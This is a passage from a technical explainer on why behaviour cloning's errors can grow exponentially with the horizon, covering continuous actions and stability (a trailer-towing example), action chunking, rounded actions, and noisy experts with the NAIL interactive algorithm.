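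Walker2d has a further problem because its actions are continuous. A student almost never reproduces the expert's joint movements exactly, so it disagrees with the expert on practically every drive. Then $\rho$ is 1, and the bound allows the student to lose the entire reward. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* cites work from control theory showing that neither the counting loss nor the log loss is suitable when actions are continuous and both the expert and the dynamics are deterministic. A useful guarantee for such tasks has to account for how far apart two actions are and how quickly the dynamics magnify a small difference.

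## Losses that grow exponentially with the horizon

In the problems so far, doubling the horizon at worst quadruples the loss. In two other settings, the loss can grow by a constant factor with every extra step. One has continuous actions, such as steering angles, and the other has an expert whose recorded actions are sometimes wrong. The growth stops once the loss nears its maximum. Until then, a somewhat longer task can require many times more recordings.

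### Steering angles never match exactly

A learner's steering angle, like the joint movements in Walker2d, almost never matches the expert's exactly: the learner might pick 2.31 degrees where the expert picks 2.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data does not solve this. In the paper's example, the expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From $N$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/N$ of the expert's action on average, but in the worst case it still picks a different action at practically every new point.

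The supervised error is then 1, so the conversion bound is no help. The *distance* between the two actions matters instead, along with how the car responds to it.

### What stability means

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of this condition. Take any two drives, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is exponentially stable if, for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

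$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; C\beta^{t}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\beta^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a single steering error of 0.01 moves the car by at most 0.01 at the next step and about 0.001 ten steps later.

Their main result assumes that errors fade both when nobody reacts to them and when the expert does. Errors may still grow when the learner reacts to them. If the learner's reactions also kept the system stable, the gap would be at most the learner's total action error times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. But a learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot check whether its reactions keep the system stable.

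### How a small error grows

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that no single smooth policy can handle. Picture a car towing a trailer, where $x$ is the car's offset from the middle of the lane and $z$ is the trailer's swing. The trailer may be heavy or light, and the learner does not know which. If nobody steers, the two numbers change as follows at each step:

| | Car's next offset | Trailer's next swing |
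|---|---|---|
| Heavy trailer | $1.4x + 0.6z$ | $-0.6x + 0.2z$ |
| Light trailer | $-0.9x + 0.6z$ | $0.2z$ |

Both vehicles are stable. With the heavy trailer, an offset would grow by 40% per step on its own, but it also makes the trailer swing, which pulls the car back.

The driver can add a correction to either number. The expert always brings the offset to zero in one step by adding $-1.4x - 0.6z$ with the heavy trailer and $0.9x - 0.6z$ with the light one. In the recordings, the car starts in the middle of the lane with the trailer swinging. The expert cancels the trailer's push, so the car stays in the middle while the swing dies away. The recordings are therefore identical for both trailers and never show how the expert corrects an offset.

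A smooth policy that copies the recordings subtracts $0.6z$ and adds some multiple $a$ of the offset. This cancels the trailer's push, so the swing no longer pulls the car back. Each step now multiplies the offset by $1.4 + a$ with the heavy trailer and by $-0.9 + a$ with the light one. For the offset to shrink, $a$ must be between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$ with the heavy trailer, and between $-0.1$ and $1.9$ with the light one. No value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which makes the offset grow by 15% per step with either trailer. An offset of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

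The construction also has to make the learner leave the middle of the lane. Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the drives in a separate region, where the correct first action is a complicated function of the starting state. The expert's first action takes the car exactly to the middle, but the learner's is slightly wrong and leaves the car a small distance away. This error is of order $\varepsilon_N = N^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the starting state and $s$ measures how smooth the function is.

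For every offline algorithm that returns what they call simple policies, there is then a problem on which the expected gap is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_N,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

$L$ limits the policy's slope and $M$ its curvature. On the expert's own states, a learner can achieve an action error of order $\varepsilon_N$. If $s = k$, then $\varepsilon_N = 1/N$, and going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the first term by about 130, so it takes about 130 times as many recordings to compensate. The second term covers learners that avoid the instability but make a visible error, because they don't copy the expert's response to the trailer.

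### Which imitators the bound covers

A policy is simple if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. A smooth neural network trained with squared error is one example, with or without fixed Gaussian noise. The bound does not depend on how the learner finds the policy, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. It does not cover learners that are given the dynamics, since they can rule out policies that make the system unstable.

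Breaking any of the three conditions can make the construction fail. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$ that each step multiplies by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, where $\rho > 1$ and the learner does not know the sign. With $\rho = 1.1$, the right correction is either $-1.1x$ or $+1.1x$, and the wrong one makes $x$ 2.2 times as large in magnitude.

- A policy that uses the step number can try the two corrections alternately. One of them brings the offset to zero.
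- A policy with memory can see what happens at the first step and work out the sign.
- A policy that tosses a coin at each step has an even chance of reaching zero every time. After ten steps it is still off centre in only one drive in 1,024, but in that drive the offset is about 2,700 times its original size.
- A policy that is not smooth can switch between the two corrections as the size of the offset changes.

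Better recordings also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction. In the trailer example, one recording of the expert correcting an offset would reveal which trailer it is. Pomerleau's shifted camera images supplied the same kind of information.

If errors fade only when the expert corrects them, no choice of policy helps in general. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_N, 1\}$ for *every* offline learner that does not know the dynamics, including those with memory. With an initial error of one in a million, the bound reaches its maximum in about 20 steps. The proof requires the state to have enough dimensions, about 43 for a 100-step episode.

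### Does action chunking help?

Many robots use action chunking, in which the policy plans a sequence of actions, executes several of them without observing the new states, and then plans again. This violates the condition that each action depends only on the current state.

In the trailer example, suppose the learner plans to cancel only the swing it sees at the start of each chunk. Any extra swing that an offset causes during the chunk can still pull the car back. After 20 steps, the offset is 18% of its original size with the heavy trailer and 12% with the light one. But if the chunks were nine steps or shorter, the offset with the heavy trailer would grow from one chunk to the next.

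Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated version of their hard problem. As they trained a standard cloned policy, its error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better than the standard policy. Executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because they did not react to errors and the system was stable by itself.

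Later tests suggest that chunking often helps real robots for a different reason, which is that it compensates for a policy's short memory. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies that saw only the two most recent camera frames. Each policy predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it executed before observing again. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, observing after every action tended to work best. Longer chunks helped when the expert also relied on earlier events that the policy could not see. With a long enough memory, the advantage of chunking disappeared.

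Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors directly on a furniture-assembly task, using a variant of DAgger. This affected the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. An earlier study found that chunking helped even when the expert relied only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that that study may have used too little training data, or that its expert failed too often.

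Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors fade during a chunk. Across twelve simulated manipulation tasks, he added a small error to one action and measured how far the robot's path diverged. In most states the trend was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, errors grew more often than they decayed, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely reversed the growth. On three of the tasks, the median growth rates correspond to a 24% to 50% increase over 24 steps. Most growth came early, so these figures do not imply exponential growth over a whole episode. They still cast doubt on the assumption that a robot's stability will remove errors during a chunk.

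### Rounded actions

Rounding every steering angle to the nearest degree makes exact agreement possible again, at the cost of a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* shows that this error need not grow exponentially. For a stable system and an expert who randomises, the gap is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}} + H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

up to a confidence term, where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average rounding error.

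This result also requires a smooth policy, but here "smooth" means that the policy's *probabilities* change little between nearby states, so that it usually picks exactly the same action in both. A learner slightly off the expert's path then usually takes the action it would take on the path, and the system's stability removes the offset. The smooth policies in the trailer example instead change their action slightly with every change in the offset, and those changes make the error grow.

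The rounding method matters too. A fixed grid can work for a deterministic expert, but a set of representative actions learned from data may put two very similar actions in different groups. In one example from the paper, the average rounding error on the expert's states is tiny, yet the rounded policy loses a constant fraction of the total reward even with unlimited data.

Another method in the paper removes the need for a smooth policy. The learner builds a model of the dynamics from the recordings and runs its policy inside the model. It executes the resulting actions in the real system without observing the states it reaches, as if the whole episode were one chunk. The rounding error adds only order $H\varepsilon_q$ to the gap, but the learner must also learn the dynamics accurately.

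The paper's lower bounds, which grow linearly with the horizon for a given error per step, apply only to offline learners that fit the rule for each step without using data from later steps. A learner with a separate rule for each step can meet this condition, but a network that shares its weights across steps does not, because the expert's actions at step 90 affect the rule the network learns for step 10.

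### Experts who make mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that must match a good expert but sees only a noisy version of it. At each step, the noisy expert follows

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

With probability $\eta$, the demonstrator draws its action from a noise distribution $\nu$ rather than the good expert's policy $\pi^*$. The car follows the drawn action in either case, so a mistake also changes the rest of the recording. The learner's data does not mark which actions were mistakes.

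A long road with a fork at the end shows why this is hard. The good expert drives straight until the last step and then turns, either always left or always right. The only reward is 1, for the correct turn. With 10% noise, each step before the fork has a 10% chance of putting the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. A mistake at the fork makes the car turn left or right at random.

| Steps | Share of recordings that reach the fork | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fork |
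|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 7 |
| 50 | 1 in 175 | about 520 |
| 100 | 1 in 34,000 | about 100,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.3 billion | about 3.8 billion |

If the expert made no mistakes, one recording would be enough, however long the drive. But a recording that ends in the ditch is equally likely whether the expert turns left or right at the fork, so it doesn't help a learner tell which. With 10,000 recordings of 100-step drives, there is a 74% chance that none reaches the fork, so every offline learner has an expected gap of at least 0.37, averaged over the two possible experts. This holds even if the learner knows the noise distribution and where every action leads.

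Sriraman and colleagues prove a general version. To come within a squared Hellinger distance of $\epsilon$ of the good expert's trajectories, every offline learner needs, on some problem, at least on the order of

$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+1}\,\epsilon}$$

recordings. The number $\kappa \ge 1$ limits how strongly the noise can favour actions that the candidate policies rarely take, and $\kappa = 1$ is enough when those policies are deterministic. The theorem as stated applies only to small values of $\epsilon$. For 100 steps and $\kappa = 1$, these are below about $10^{-32}$, far smaller than anyone would need. The fork example is more informative because it shows the same exponential growth at ordinary levels of error.

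The growth matters only when an episode is likely to contain a mistake, so $\eta$ must not be much smaller than $1/H$. With 0.1% noise instead of 10%, about 91% of 100-step recordings reach the fork.

### Letting the learner drive

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the expert label the learner's own outputs. In a language model, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the token it would have produced at each point.

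Both possible experts drive straight until the fork at the end, so the learner can do the same and reach it every time. Noise can still corrupt the expert's answer there, but it no longer puts the car in a ditch. The noisy expert names the correct turn with probability 0.95, so after three drives the majority of its answers is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. When the noise distribution is known, its expected squared Hellinger distance from the good expert after $N$ rounds is at most of order

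$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}}.$$

The number of rounds needed for a fixed error therefore grows with $H^2$ if $\log|\Pi|$ stays the same. They also prove that some problems require a number of rounds proportional to $H$.

If the good expert is deterministic, a second algorithm works without knowing the noise. Suppose that the noise level is at most $\alpha$ and that the noise never gives any one action a probability above $q$. As long as $\alpha(1+q) < 1$, the expected squared distance is at most of order

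$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\big(1-\alpha(1+q)\big)^2 N}.$$

In the fork example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $q = 1$, noise raises this bound by a factor of only about 1.6 at any horizon. Foster and colleagues found no worst-case advantage for interaction when the expert makes no mistakes, but the advantage can be exponential when the expert is noisy.

Sriraman and colleagues tested a practical version of NAIL on small transformers that added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running total. They gave the teacher 20% noise and randomised everything it wrote after its first wrong total, so only about 0.3% of the offline recordings were fully correct. Behaviour cloning failed, while NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation also failed. It sampled the student's tokens at random, which often produced a wrong total and made the teacher's later feedback useless. NAIL instead had the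 student write its most likely token at each step. In the noise-free version of the task, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

### Comparison with the 2010 example

Ross and Bagnell's example has no learner, so it doesn't restrict a learner's policies or data. A learner that copies the example's recordings never takes the side road, so it doesn't matter that they don't show it. With continuous actions, however, the learner always strays slightly from the expert's path and needs to learn how the expert would correct the error.

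For stable systems, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues comes from restrictions on the form of the policy, so a learner with the same recordings can avoid it by using memory or longer chunks. The bound for noisy experts comes from limits in the data. In the long-road example, the correct policy is simply to drive straight and then turn left, but an offline learner can rarely tell that left is correct. A more complex policy would not help, but a few drives with the expert answering at the fork would.
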